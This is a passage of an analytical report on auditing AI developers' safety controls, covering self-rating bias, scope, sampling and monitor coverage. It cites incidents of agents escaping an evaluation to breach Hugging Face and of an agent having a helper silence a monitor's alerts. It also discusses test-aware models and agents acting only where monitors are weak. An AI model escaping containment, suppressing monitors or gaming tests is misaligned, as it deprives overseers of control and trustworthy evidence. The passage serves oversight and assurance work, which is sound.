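A cruder comparison covers more agencies. In 2016–17, 60.2 per cent of agencies reported that they complied with the four controls. By 2018, ANAO had audited 14 agencies and found four compliant, or 29 per cent. But it had chosen those agencies deliberately and audited them in different years. For example, it picked the three in the 2018 audit because of the character and sensitivity of the information they held. The gap of 31 percentage points is therefore a poor estimate of how much agencies overstate their compliance, though, like the closer audits, it suggests that they do overstate it.

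### How a rating comes to be too high

**Rating the plan.** A team can easily rate a control on its written plan rather than on how it works in practice. ANAO's *Administration of the Revised Protective Security Policy Framework* (2022) deals with physical security, such as controlling who can enter a building. The Department of Social Services had given itself the top rating, "embedded", for three policies, and its security plan alone might well have supported that rating. ANAO considered the department largely effective, with a plan and a variety of measures in place, but found that it had not always followed the plan. When staff could not inspect a site in person, they used a method that gave less assurance and did not record why or what they found. The department also left sites it shared with others out of its monitoring.

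Old evidence creates a similar problem, because it shows how a control used to work. In the 2018 audit, ANAO found that agencies had mostly relied on control assessments that were more than six months old when they reported. In 2022–23, agencies that used supplier-hosted finance or personnel software told ANAO that they relied on documents prepared when they first approved the system, and those documents may not have been updated since.

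**Rating the whole environment.** An agency can also check the wrong level of a system. In 2022–23, six of the 20 agencies said they met the requirements for restricting administrators' accounts. ANAO found weaknesses at two of them because they did not properly monitor what privileged users did inside the finance and personnel applications and their databases. The agencies had assessed the systems that hosted the applications. An agency could tightly control access to its servers and still not notice when a privileged user of the payroll application changed an employee's bank details.

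The agencies told ANAO in 2020–21 that they concentrated on protecting their whole environment because they saw the risk to financial information as equivalent to the risk to that environment. This may be a sensible way to spend a security budget, but it is a poor basis for telling a finance director that the payroll is safe. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error.

Broad ratings can also look much better than specific ones. *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience*, from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, reports that 92 per cent of agencies were rated "Effective" overall for protective security in 2024–25, but only 79 per cent for technology security alone. In 2025, only 22 per cent reached the second maturity level for eight basic cyber protections, even after counting other measures that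 compensated for gaps. These figures measure different things, so the lowest does not disprove the highest. But a minister who saw only the overall rating would have little idea how many agencies fell short of that level.

In the 2018 audit, neither the Treasury nor the National Archives could produce the evidence and analysis behind its self-assessment. ANAO had to examine the controls to establish that the Treasury's rating was accurate and the National Archives' was not. It took the missing records as a sign that senior managers had not challenged the assessments enough, which is hard to do without recorded evidence.

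An organisation can fix this problem without an outside assessor. According to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* (2026), ANAO found limited evidence for the earlier self-assessments of the department that runs the Australian Parliament's computer network, but the department had backed its latest one, for 2024–25, with tests of its controls. Better evidence can make a rating more trustworthy without improving security, and the department had still implemented seven of the eight compulsory protections below the required standard.

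**Using loose criteria.** Even careful staff can reach the wrong answer if the scale is badly designed. In 2018, ANAO compared a government maturity model with the detailed security rules it was meant to support. To reach level three for restricting which programs could run, an agency needed only one of the five compulsory controls, plus an optional measure. It could leave out the rule against letting users switch the protection off, which ANAO thought would undermine the protection. The model could also produce a rating that was too low, since an agency with all five compulsory controls could still miss level three if it lacked the optional measure.

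A rating can also change when the control has not. In the 2022–23 review, the share of agencies at the lowest level rose from 5 to 30 per cent. ANAO attributed the increase to changes in the requirements.

In its 2022 audit, ANAO criticised the Attorney-General's Department for not addressing the risk of "optimism bias" in agencies' security self-assessments. The department had no other basis for reporting to the government on agencies' security. According to iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity*, a committee that examined agencies' audited accounts shared this concern and asked the government to consider external checks.

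Optimism is a plausible cause of overstatement, because people who built a control know how much work went into it and see it on the many days when nothing goes wrong. Even agencies that give themselves modest ratings can be too generous. Services Australia, which delivers welfare payments, rated itself only "developing" for physical security, and ANAO still found that rating inaccurate for two of three policies in at least some years. Auditors, however, can observe a rating and a control but not the rater's thinking. When ANAO explained an error, it usually cited administrative faults such as an outdated plan or incomplete paperwork. Nobody has measured how much overstatement would remain if agencies corrected those faults.

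**Incentives.** Australian agencies seem to have had little to lose by admitting weakness. The government did not publish individual agencies' ratings, because officials feared that attackers would use them. ANAO found in Report 32 that the arrangements to help ministers hold agencies to account were too weak to drive improvement. In 2018–19, 72 per cent of agencies reported that they had not fully implemented the cyber policy. An agency that wanted more money for security might even have found a low rating useful. So the Australian audits show that some agencies overrate themselves even when the reward is small, but they reveal little about how people rate themselves when a good rating is worth a great deal to them.

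### Which causes are stronger at an AI developer

Loose criteria are probably a bigger problem for AI. Australian agencies had a list of named controls and a detailed technical manual but still disagreed with the auditors about what counted as compliance. Developers of the most capable AI systems do not yet have an agreed list like that.

A team assessing its own agent monitor can choose what counts as a monitored run. It might count a run if the monitor read the record at any time, only if the monitor scored it early enough for someone to stop the agent, or only if an employee also reviewed every alert. Suppose these definitions give coverage of 95, 80 and 60 per cent. The team could truthfully report any of the three, but a director who saw "95 per cent monitored" would probably assume that someone could have intervened in nearly all the runs.

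Incentives to overstate are also likely to be stronger. If a release date depends on whether safeguards are adequate, the team has a reason to choose the 95 per cent definition, and its managers have a reason not to ask about the others. For some developers, a low rating could also trigger a pause they have promised. Once Illinois can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, staff will have more reason to make the controls work, but also more reason not to record failures.

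Evidence also goes out of date faster for AI systems. An Australian agency relying on a six-month-old assessment still had much the same computers, but an AI developer might already have replaced the model that was tested.

Rating the whole environment is a serious danger when a company's systems differ as much as its main platform and research cluster do. In a government department, the finance application and the server that hosts it at least belong to the same installation.

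Missing evidence may be less of a problem for AI systems than for building inspections. AI agents act through software that can record every command, whereas a building inspector has to write up the inspection. If a developer keeps complete logs, an assessor can reconstruct months later what the monitor did. This advantage disappears if the developer deletes the logs early or runs some agents without logging them.

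AI also adds a difficulty that the Australian auditors did not face. Unlike an operating system, a model might behave better because it recognises a test, as Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.5 suggests. A safety team or an outside assessor could therefore test a control thoroughly, keep every record and still rate it too highly because the agents behaved unusually well during the test.

It is not known whether AI staff are more optimistic than Australian officials. Safety researchers spend much of their time looking for failures, so they may judge controls more harshly than the average IT department does. But the self-assessment is often filled in by the engineers who run a control day to day, and they may not share that habit.

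### What recent AI failures add

Most of the direct evidence from AI companies comes from cases where something went wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they started from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI presumably would not have run the evaluation if it had believed the agents could reach another company's systems, so its staff probably thought their containment was better than it was. The outside testers at AISI made a similar misjudgement about their own test environment, which suggests that an organisation can overrate its controls even when it has no product to sell.

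This is important evidence because isolation is one of the easier safeguards to define. An agent either can reach an outside system or can't. If skilled staff can be wrong about that, there is little reason to trust their judgment on vaguer matters, such as whether a monitor would notice subtle sabotage. Still, these incidents are a poor guide to how often developers overrate their controls, because test environments that fail are more likely to make the news than those that hold, and nobody has published the number that held. It would also help to know how the staff had rated the environment beforehand, if they had rated it at all. They may have recognised a risk and accepted it, which would be a bad decision but wouldn't mean they had overrated the control.

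The closest AI equivalent to an Australian audit may be METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, because Anthropic made a specific claim about its training and corrected it after METR asked for details. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's other statements on trust, so no one can calculate what share of them were right.

The new flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring system are weaker evidence of overstatement, because nearly any careful reviewer will find flaws in a complicated system. To show that OpenAI had overrated the system, the reviewers would have needed a record of how well OpenAI had said it worked.

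### A study that could settle the question

The Australian audits give reason to doubt a good self-rating that nobody has checked, but they don't show how much to lower an AI developer's ratings. They cover a few agencies in one government, and ANAO did not choose those agencies at random. ANAO also sometimes applied a stricter test than the agency had, particularly when it examined an application that the agency had not assessed separately. No published study appears to compare self-rated controls with verified ones across AI developers. Stelling and colleagues scored only what developers had published, not whether their controls worked.

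In a better study, developers would first rate each important control on each system where it should operate, using definitions agreed in advance. They would give the ratings to a third party before any assessor arrived, so that nobody could revise them later. The researchers would then pick controls at random, including some with low ratings, because checking only highly rated controls would hide any understatement. The assessors would not know the ratings.

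After the assessors reported on a control, the researchers would compare the report with the team's rating and record whether the evidence confirmed the rating, contradicted it or was too thin to tell. Recording the last two separately would avoid the ambiguity in ANAO's 2020–21 result. The researchers could also tell a random half of the teams, before they rated anything, that an outsider would definitely check their work. If those teams rated themselves lower than the other teams did for controls that turned out to be equally good, the prospect of a check would be making people more honest or more careful.

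The study could be moderate in size. Researchers would need to check roughly 96 top ratings, or eight at each of 12 developers, to estimate the share that are sound to within about 10 percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level. In practice they would need more, because controls at one company share managers and habits, so eight results from one company provide less information than eight from different companies. Persuading developers to take part would be harder than checking the ratings. The companies with the least accurate ratings would have the most reason to refuse, and if they did, the study would make the industry look better than it is.

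Australia plans something similar. According to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*, the government will run a pilot to verify agencies' self-assessments for 2024–25, partly to counter optimism bias. For AI, the results of the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could be compared with developers' own ratings. Each developer would only have to record its ratings before the auditor arrived.

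## How scope is set and samples are drawn

An auditor's findings can confirm or contradict a developer's ratings only if both cover the same systems over the same months. Auditors call these boundaries the scope, which must be set before testing starts. The scope usually contains far more records than anyone can read, so the assessor tests a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. An assessor can carry out every test correctly and still wrongly reassure people about a company if a serious gap lies outside the scope or the sample.

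### Four choices before any testing

The assessor needs criteria, the conditions a control must meet to pass. Someone must also decide which systems to examine, what period to cover and what, if anything, to leave out.

Suppose a developer's agents completed 200,000 runs between April and June, 160,000 on the main platform and 40,000 on a research cluster with no monitor. The platform's monitor crashed for a weekend in May and missed 3,200 runs. The only criterion is that the monitor scored the run.

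| Scope | Runs in scope | Runs the monitor scored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company, April to June | 200,000 | 156,800 | 78.4% |
| Main platform, April to June | 160,000 | 156,800 | 98% |
| Main platform, June only | About 53,000 | All of them | 100% |

All three percentages are accurate, but a director who saw only the last one would have no reason to ask about the cluster or May. A stricter criterion, such as requiring each run to be scored in time to stop it, could lower every figure in the table.

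The criterion also affects what period the sample must cover, because a conclusion about how a monitor operated needs evidence from the whole period. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling in audits of listed companies, an auditor should ideally use a selection method that could pick items from any part of the period. If the conclusion is about a quarter, testing only June's runs would leave out April and May.

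Exclusions are easy to overlook. A scope might leave out "systems undergoing migration", and the research cluster might be one of them. The exclusion may be justified if, for example, the company plans to shut down the cluster in two weeks and auditing it would waste money. But the assessor should state the size of the exclusion, in this case 40,000 runs or a fifth of the total, next to the conclusion, because most readers would learn nothing from a footnote that gave only the name of a project.

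### Who sets the scope

In an internal audit, most of these choices follow from the audit plan. The chief audit executive proposes this plan and the board approves it, as Gomez and colleagues describe. If the auditors find the research cluster halfway through an audit of the platform, the chief audit executive can ask the board to add it, and the cluster's managers should have no veto.

A contract usually sets the scope of an outside engagement. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most of these contracts were custom and confidential. Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. An outside assessor who hears about the cluster in the third week may need a new agreement, more money and another security review before looking at it, and by then the report may be due.

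Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when problems emerge, and to define their own measures instead of only validating a method the company chose. A law can settle some of this in advance, as Illinois's does by setting a yearly cycle and listing the duties to check. An outside assessor often has less control over scope than an internal auditor with a supportive board, but can at least refuse the work if the company insists on a scope that would mislead people.

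### Four abstraction errors

People who set a scope in good faith can still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error and do not consider them rare, because it is easy to audit what is most visible and miss what is most dangerous, often without intending to.

An assessor may examine the best-behaved system and treat it as typical, which the paper calls "portfolio blindness". Suppose an assessor tests a developer's public chatbot for a month and finds that its filters work well. The developer has also supplied a pharmaceutical company with a version that has looser filters and extra training in chemistry, and runs in the company's own data centre. The finding about the chatbot is still correct, but it is not evidence about the chemistry version, which is probably more dangerous.

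Configuration drift occurs when the system in use differs from the one the assessor tested, or comes to differ later, even if the model never changes. For example, an assessor might test a staging copy (a test version of the live service) that sends every request to the developer's newest model, while on busy weekday afternoons the live service sends some requests to a smaller model with an older filter. The assessor's conclusion would be unreliable for those requests from the day it was published. The assessor can reduce this risk by comparing the staging copy's settings with those of the live service and listing the changes that would invalidate the conclusion.

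Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. For example, one agent may be able to read confidential files but not send anything outside the company, while another can send messages outside but not read confidential files. An assessor who tested each agent separately would pass both. But if they share a folder, the first agent can leave a file there and the second can send it out. No number of tests on either agent alone would reveal this route. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong surrounding controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies, so an assessor who looked only at the model could instead overstate the danger.

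Finally, strong controls on a public interface can distract an assessor from weak internal security. A developer may check every customer's identity, limit how many requests each one can make and watch for abuse, while dozens of contractors can access the storage that holds the model's weights. An assessor who examined only the public interface would give the company a good report. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen intellectual property related to AI research from at least two frontier AI companies.

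Brundage and colleagues recommend treating the whole company as the most important level of analysis and examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. They concede that this is hard. A narrower audit can still be useful if the auditor explains how the part examined relates to the rest of the company. An assessor with a small budget could check one simple thing about every system, such as whether a monitor is running, before spending weeks on any of them.

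### What the sample stands for

Once the scope is fixed, the assessor has to define the population, meaning every item that the conclusion will cover. GAO (2026), the office that audits the US government for Congress, has a financial audit manual with advice that suits a company with several computing platforms. Under the manual, auditors may treat several locations as one population if the controls at each are parts of one overall system. They should consider how uniform the controls are, whether local staff can change them, how much central oversight there is, and whether anyone will need a separate conclusion for each location. If the locations are separate populations, each needs its own sample and evaluation.

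By that test, the main platform and the research cluster are clearly separate, because different teams run them and only one has a monitor. An assessor who pooled runs from both would be estimating an average that doesn't describe either of them.

### How many runs to test

Suppose the monitor failed to score 5 per cent of runs. If an assessor picks one run at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that the monitor scored it. For two runs, the chance that it scored both is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. For 59 runs, it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, which comes to about 4.9 per cent. So if the true failure rate were 5 per cent or more, an assessor who tested 59 random runs would find at least one deviation at least 95 per cent of the time. (A deviation is a sampled item for which the control did not operate as required.)

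The general formula for a sample in which the assessor expects to find no deviations is

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate), rounded up.

The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate at which the assessor would still rely on the control. The formula gives these sample sizes.

| Tolerable rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
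| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more runs, but cutting the tolerable failure rate to one-tenth takes about ten times as many. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022) notes that the size of the population hardly matters once it is large. A random sample of 59 runs supports much the same conclusion whether it is drawn from 20,000 runs or 20 million.

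The 95 per cent describes how often this method would expose a monitor that failed at the tolerable rate. It is not the share of runs that the monitor scored, or the probability that the monitor works. Even after a clean result, the monitor may have missed some runs. Among 200,000 runs, a failure rate just under 5 per cent would leave almost 10,000 unscored.

Auditors in other fields use similar numbers. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true deviation rate above 5 per cent is acceptably low. GAO usually tests 45 items at 90 per cent confidence, but for some compliance tests it uses 58 at 95 per cent, one fewer than the formula requires. HUD, the US housing department, sets a minimum of 65 items for 95 per cent confidence and a tolerable rate of 5 per cent.

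### Allowing for a deviation

An assessor who fails a control after a single deviation will reject many good controls. If a monitor misses only 1 per cent of runs, an assessor who tests 59 runs has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one deviation. The assessor can reduce this risk by planning a larger sample and allowing one deviation. At 95 per cent confidence and a tolerable deviation rate of 5 per cent, this raises the sample from 59 to 93 runs and lowers the chance of wrongly failing the same monitor to about 24 per cent.

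The assessor must choose between these plans before seeing any results. Suppose an assessor tests 59 runs, finds one deviation, then tests 34 more and passes the monitor because the extra runs are clean. A monitor with a true failure rate of 5 per cent could then pass on either the first sample or the enlarged one, which raises its chance of passing from about 4.9 to 7.5 per cent. GAO therefore tells auditors not to enlarge a failed sample and judge it by the original tables, and generally to consult a sampling specialist before selecting more items.

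### Why 5 per cent may be too high for AI

The auditor sets the tolerable deviation rate by judgement, and this choice matters more than the arithmetic. According to the PCAOB, an auditor who wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone might accept a rate of 5 per cent or less, while one who has other evidence might accept 10 per cent or more. Errors in the accounts should be rarer than deviations, because a payment that lacks a recorded approval may still have been proper.

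Most of the runs that an agent monitor misses will be harmless, but if an agent copies a model's weights to an outside server in one of them, thousands of harmless runs do not make up for it. A financial auditor, by contrast, can often add up small errors and compare the total with an amount that would matter to investors.

GAO says its financial auditors generally use 90 per cent confidence when testing controls because they also learn about the controls from other work, including tests of the transactions themselves. An AI assessor may have no comparable way to find out whether an unmonitored agent did harm. An assessor who uses the sample sizes of 45 or 59 items familiar from finance is therefore relying on assumptions that may not hold for AI. For runs that could cause severe damage, a tolerable rate of 0.1 per cent, which requires a sample of almost 3,000, would be easier to defend.

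### Random, stratified and judgement samples

The formula works only if the assessor selects items at random. Every item then has a known chance of selection, so the assessor can calculate how far the sample might differ from the population. Choosing every fiftieth run from a random starting point usually works too, but IAASA warns auditors to check that the interval does not match a pattern in the records. If every fiftieth run is an automatic backup, the sample could consist entirely of backups.

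In a stratified sample, the assessor divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws from each. This helps when an important group is small. If a sensitive research system accounts for 0.5 per cent of the company's runs, a random sample of 59 from the whole company has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the assessor makes that system a separate stratum, they can guarantee it 59 tests of its own.

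A judgement sample consists of items the assessor picks deliberately, perhaps because they look suspicious or carry more risk. A skilled assessor may find a fault much sooner this way than by picking items at random. But the assessor cannot project the results onto the rest of the items, according to the standard on audit evidence from the FRC, the British audit regulator.

| Sample | Suitable conclusion if every item passes | Main weakness |
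|---|---|---|
| Random | The failure rate in the population is probably below a stated limit | May include few or no items from a small group |
| Stratified | The failure rate in each sampled stratum is probably below its own limit | No conclusion about a stratum that nobody sampled |
| Judgement | The control worked for the items examined | No estimate for the rest |

The last row applies only to good results. One failure in a judgement sample disproves the claim that the monitor scored every run, though the assessor would not know how common such failures were. So it often makes sense to use both a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a judgement sample to look for problems. The assessor should report the two samples' results separately, because mixing suspicious items into the random sample would distort the estimate.

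Taking all the runs from one convenient week is what IAASA calls "block selection". It says auditors should rarely use this method to draw conclusions about a whole population, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other.

### Forty systems and one failed control

An assessor often has to choose systems before choosing runs. Suppose a developer has 40 systems, each with its own monitor, and one monitor has stopped working. If the assessor has time to examine five systems and picks them at random, the chance of missing the broken monitor is 35 in 40, or 87.5 per cent.

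To have a 95 per cent chance of including a particular system, the assessor would have to examine 38 of the company's 40. The earlier formula does not apply here because it assumes a large population. For a rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, it would give a sample of 119 systems, almost three times as many as the company has. IAASA observes that for small populations sampling may be less efficient than other ways of getting evidence. With 40 systems, it is usually sensible to check all of them quickly.

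The assessor learns nothing about the other 35 systems by testing more runs in the five chosen ones. If the assessor tested 59 runs in each of the five and found no deviations, the report could truthfully mention 295 clean runs, which would sound like strong evidence about the whole company.

Repeating the exercise every year helps less than one might expect. If the assessor drew a fresh random five each year and nobody fixed the monitor, the assessor would still have a 34 per cent chance of missing it over eight years. An assessor who avoided repeats would reach every system within eight years, but that is too long to leave a monitor broken.

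Another option is to sample runs from across the company. If the system with the broken monitor produces one in 40 runs, a random sample of 59 has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of its runs. If it is a small research system that produces one run in 1,000, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, even though that system could well be the one that most needs attention.

### When runs resemble each other

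The formula also assumes that each run provides separate evidence. Runs from the same deployment, meaning one team's installation of the agents, share settings, permissions and staff. If the monitor works on one run, it will probably work on the next, so the second test adds less information than the first.

Suppose an assessor picks ten of a developer's several hundred deployments at random, tests 30 runs from each, and finds no deviations in the 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the assessor could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the deviation rate was below about 1 per cent.

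Survey statisticians correct for clustering with a figure called the design effect. It depends on the number of items taken from each group, m, and on the correlation within groups, ρ, which is 0 if runs from the same deployment are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same result:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 30 runs per deployment and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 300 runs therefore carry about as much information as 300 / 6.8 ≈ 44 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 1 per cent to about 6.6 per cent. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from an American accounting guide, gives similar limits of 1.0 per cent for 300 clean items and 6.5 per cent for 45.

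This correction is approximate, and the correlation is an invented figure. An assessor who found no deviations could not estimate the correlation from the sample, because all 300 results would be the same. The assessor would need evidence from earlier periods or a cautious assumption based on how much the deployments share. In the extreme case where every run in a deployment had the same result, the 300 runs would provide only as much information as ten independent runs, and the upper limit would be about 26 per cent.

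A better design would use the same number of tests but take three runs from each of 100 deployments. With the same correlation, the design effect would be 1.4, so the 300 runs would be worth about 214 independent ones and the upper limit would be about 1.4 per cent. Access is likely to be the obstacle, since an assessor may need separate approval and new staff interviews for every deployment. A report that gives only the number of runs tested omits the number of deployments they came from, which is what readers most need to know.

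### Rare, concentrated and concealed failures

Sampling measures common, evenly spread failures well, but the failures at an AI developer that worry people most may be rare and unevenly spread. If a monitor misses one run in 10,000, a random sample of 299 has only a 3 per cent chance of including such a run. The assessor would need a sample of almost 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

Concentrated failures are a problem even when they are not especially rare. When the monitor crashed in May, it missed 2 per cent of the platform's runs for the quarter, and a random sample of 59 runs would have a 30 per cent chance of including none of them. If the assessor did find one, the manager might describe it as a one-off. IAASA allows an auditor to treat a deviation as unrepresentative only in extremely rare circumstances and after further work that gives a high degree of certainty. It also suggests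 looking for a feature that several deviations share, such as a location or a period, and then examining every item with that feature. Here, the assessor could pull the records for the whole weekend and find the rest of the 3,200 runs.

Concealment is harder to deal with because a larger sample may not help. If a reviewer closes alerts without reading them and marks each one "reviewed", an assessor who looks only for that mark will pass every alert, whether the sample contains 59 or 59,000. The PCAOB treats this kind of mistake as a separate risk from sampling, since an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss what is wrong. The assessor could instead read the agent's record and decide whether the reviewer should have stopped the run. The assessor could also check how long each alert stayed open, since a reviewer who closes 40 alerts in two minutes has probably not read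 them.

Auditing standards block one simple form of concealment, which is deleting records. Under both the Irish and the American standards, if a document is missing and the auditor has no other suitable way to test the item, the item normally counts as a deviation. A developer that deleted the log of an awkward run would therefore gain nothing if the assessor selected that run. The assessor should also draw the sample after the period ends, using random numbers that staff cannot predict. Otherwise, staff could tidy up the records they expected the assessor to choose.

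A capable agent trying to avoid oversight might take harmful actions only where it had learned that the monitor was weak. A random sample could then accurately show that the monitor missed few runs, even if those runs contained most of the harm.

### Testing every item by machine

The PCAOB's standard allows auditors to sample when the cost of examining all the data outweighs the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Otherwise, they must examine all of it. They must also individually examine any items for which they cannot justify accepting some sampling risk. Both principles favor complete testing of an AI developer's most dangerous systems, particularly because agents leave machine-readable records.

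The FRC says that testing every item may be appropriate when there are only a few large items, when the risk is significant and other methods do not provide enough evidence, or when an information system repeats a process in a way that makes checking everything cost-effective. It considers complete testing unlikely for controls. That is reasonable for a manager's signature on a paper form, but less persuasive for an agent monitor, which performs the same automatic process on every run and may also meet the second condition.

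For the developer with 200,000 runs, the assessor could write a short program that compares the list of runs with the monitor's list of scores. If both lists were complete, the program would find all 43,200 unscored runs, with no sampling error. The assessor could then sort them by location and date, instead of investigating each one, and would see that 40,000 came from the research cluster and the other 3,200 from one weekend in May. A random sample of 59 runs would very probably have revealed a problem on the cluster, but it would have contained, on average, only one run from that weekend.

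PCAOB (2024) reported that financial auditors sometimes use software to analyse every transaction in an account, which can reveal risks they had not previously identified. But its inspectors found that some auditors had not properly evaluated whether the company's data was relevant and reliable, or had not properly followed up items the software identified. Its investor advisers worried that auditors might rely too heavily on information the company had produced. An AI assessor who accepts the developer's logs without question would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

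If a program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 200,000 runs, the assessor would have 2,000 false alarms to follow up. It would be better to sort the flagged runs by likely cause and draw a random sample from each group than to raise the threshold until the number looked manageable, which is how engineers weaken monitors.

A program is also much better at checking whether something happened than whether someone did it well. It can establish that the monitor scored a run and that an employee closed the alert within an hour, but it is less reliable at judging whether the employee was right to let the agent continue. If the monitor raised 2,000 alerts in the quarter, the assessor could use software to check that someone had closed every one, then have specialists review a random sample of 59 in depth. The specialists should review every alert about agents that can reach model weights or change security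 settings, if there are few enough.

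## What evidence of coverage has to prove

A program that checks every agent run against the monitor's scores will still miss a run that nobody put on the list. Any coverage percentage has the same weakness. It divides the number of systems a control reaches by the number it ought to reach, and the people who report it usually know the first number much better than the second. The percentage means very little until somebody shows that the second number includes every system the control ought to reach.

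### A register with 150 workloads missing

By the next quarter, July to September, the invented developer has a register of its agent workloads. A workload is a continuing use of agents with its own purpose, settings and permissions, such as one team's coding assistant or a series of tests on a new model. The register lists 1,000 workloads and the monitor reads 970 of them, so the safety team reports 97 per cent coverage.

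An assessor then obtains the company's compute records, which log the use of its chips, and counts 1,150 workloads. Nobody had registered the other 150, most of which run on the research cluster, and none of them has a monitor. True coverage is therefore 970 out of 1,150, or 84.3 per cent. It helps to split this figure in two:

true coverage = monitored share of the register × registered share of all workloads = 0.97 × (1,000 / 1,150) = 0.843.

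The safety team can calculate the first share from its own files and raise it by connecting more monitors, but it cannot calculate the second from those files. If the team connected monitors to all 1,000 registered workloads and reported 100 per cent, true coverage would be only 87 per cent.

Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of violations in the workloads it reads. A director working from the register would expect it to catch 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3 per cent, of all violations. If violations are spread evenly across the 1,150 workloads, it catches 75.9 per cent. If half of the violations occur in the unmonitored workloads, it catches 45 per cent. An uneven spread is quite likely, because people tend to skip registration when they are in a hurry or trying something new, and may also be careless about permissions then.

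When the team adds the 150 workloads to its register, reported coverage will fall from 97 to 84.3 per cent, although the company will be no less safe. A board that treats the fall as a failure gives staff a reason not to look for missing workloads next time.

### Six things to establish

A complete population is the first requirement, but a complete list of systems does not prove that a control worked on them.

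| What the evidence must establish | What the assessor would look for | A typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| The population is complete | A register that agrees with records from outside the safety team | 150 unregistered workloads |
| Each control is mapped to each system | A named monitor for every workload | Two teams each assume that the other's monitor covers a shared workload |
| The control operated for the whole period | A regular signal from the monitor, July to September | A weekend with no signal |
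| The tested configuration was the one in use | Matching versions, thresholds, tools and permissions | An engineer raised the threshold after the test |
| Exceptions are listed with reasons | An owner, a reason and an end date for each | "Temporary" exceptions from last year |
| The conclusion has an expiry condition | A date, and the changes that would end it sooner | Customers still rely on a report about an old model |

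Mapping matters most when a developer relies on several controls. Suppose it has five, and each covers 97 per cent of workloads. If the gaps all fall on the same workloads, 97 per cent of workloads have all five controls. If the gaps never overlap, only 85 per cent do. The five percentages are the same in both cases, so the assessor needs a grid with a row for every workload and a column for every control.

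To prove that the monitor ran all quarter, the developer could have it write a short log entry every minute, even when it finds nothing. July to September contains 132,480 minutes, so a 48-hour crash would leave 2,880 missing entries. But a monitor can keep running without its alerts reaching anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent ordered a helper agent to suppress a monitor's alerts, and the helper emptied the lists of people who received them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human got an alert. Planted test files would expose this if the assessor waited for a person to respond instead of accepting a log entry as proof.

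The list of exceptions separates decisions from oversights. The hypothetical developer knew that 30 registered workloads had no monitor, but nobody had made any decision about the other 150. Somebody may have had a good reason for leaving the 30 unmonitored, for instance that their agents could read only public web pages, and a director can disagree with that reason.

### Reconciling the register

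Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing and explaining every difference. One record should come from people who do not run the control and have their own reasons to be accurate. A cloud supplier wants payment for every hour of computing it provides, and a security department needs to know who holds which credentials. Neither has much reason to make the monitor's coverage look good. If the safety team had built its register by filtering the compute records, agreement between the register and those records would prove little.

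The direction of the comparison also matters. An assessor who starts from the register and looks for each workload will find out whether the listed workloads exist. To find missing ones, the assessor has to start from the compute records and look for each workload on the register, because no sample from the register, however large, can contain an unregistered workload. Financial auditors searching for debts that a company has left out of its accounts likewise start from suppliers' statements and later payments.

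The assessor should take the raw records for the whole quarter from the system that creates them, because a spreadsheet prepared by the safety team may already leave something out. After agreeing on what counts as one workload, the assessor should match the records against the register and ask about every entry that appears on only one of them. Some entries found only on the register may be projects that have ended but still have monitors attached, which raise the reported percentage without protecting anything.

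Compute records may also be incomplete, and a third list can help to estimate by how much. Suppose the assessor picks 400 workloads at random from the security department's access records and finds 380 of them in the compute records. This suggests the compute records contain about 95 per cent of all workloads. The true total would then be about 1,150 / 0.95, or 1,210, and coverage would be nearer 80 per cent. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing some, then counting the marked ones in a later catch. The method assumes that workloads missing from one list are no more likely than the rest to be missing from the other. An agent running on a partner's hardware under a borrowed account could be missing from both, and the estimate of 1,210 would then be too low.

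### OpenAI's aim of monitoring every workload with tools

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* set a goal of monitoring the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning, in "all workloads where the model is connected to tools". The company's earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research.

The July break-in is a good argument for this goal. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, OpenAI had no misalignment monitors active in the evaluations where the break-in began, so those evaluations were its equivalent of the research cluster. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. If that is right, better coverage might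 have prevented the breach. But Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published, and OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors.

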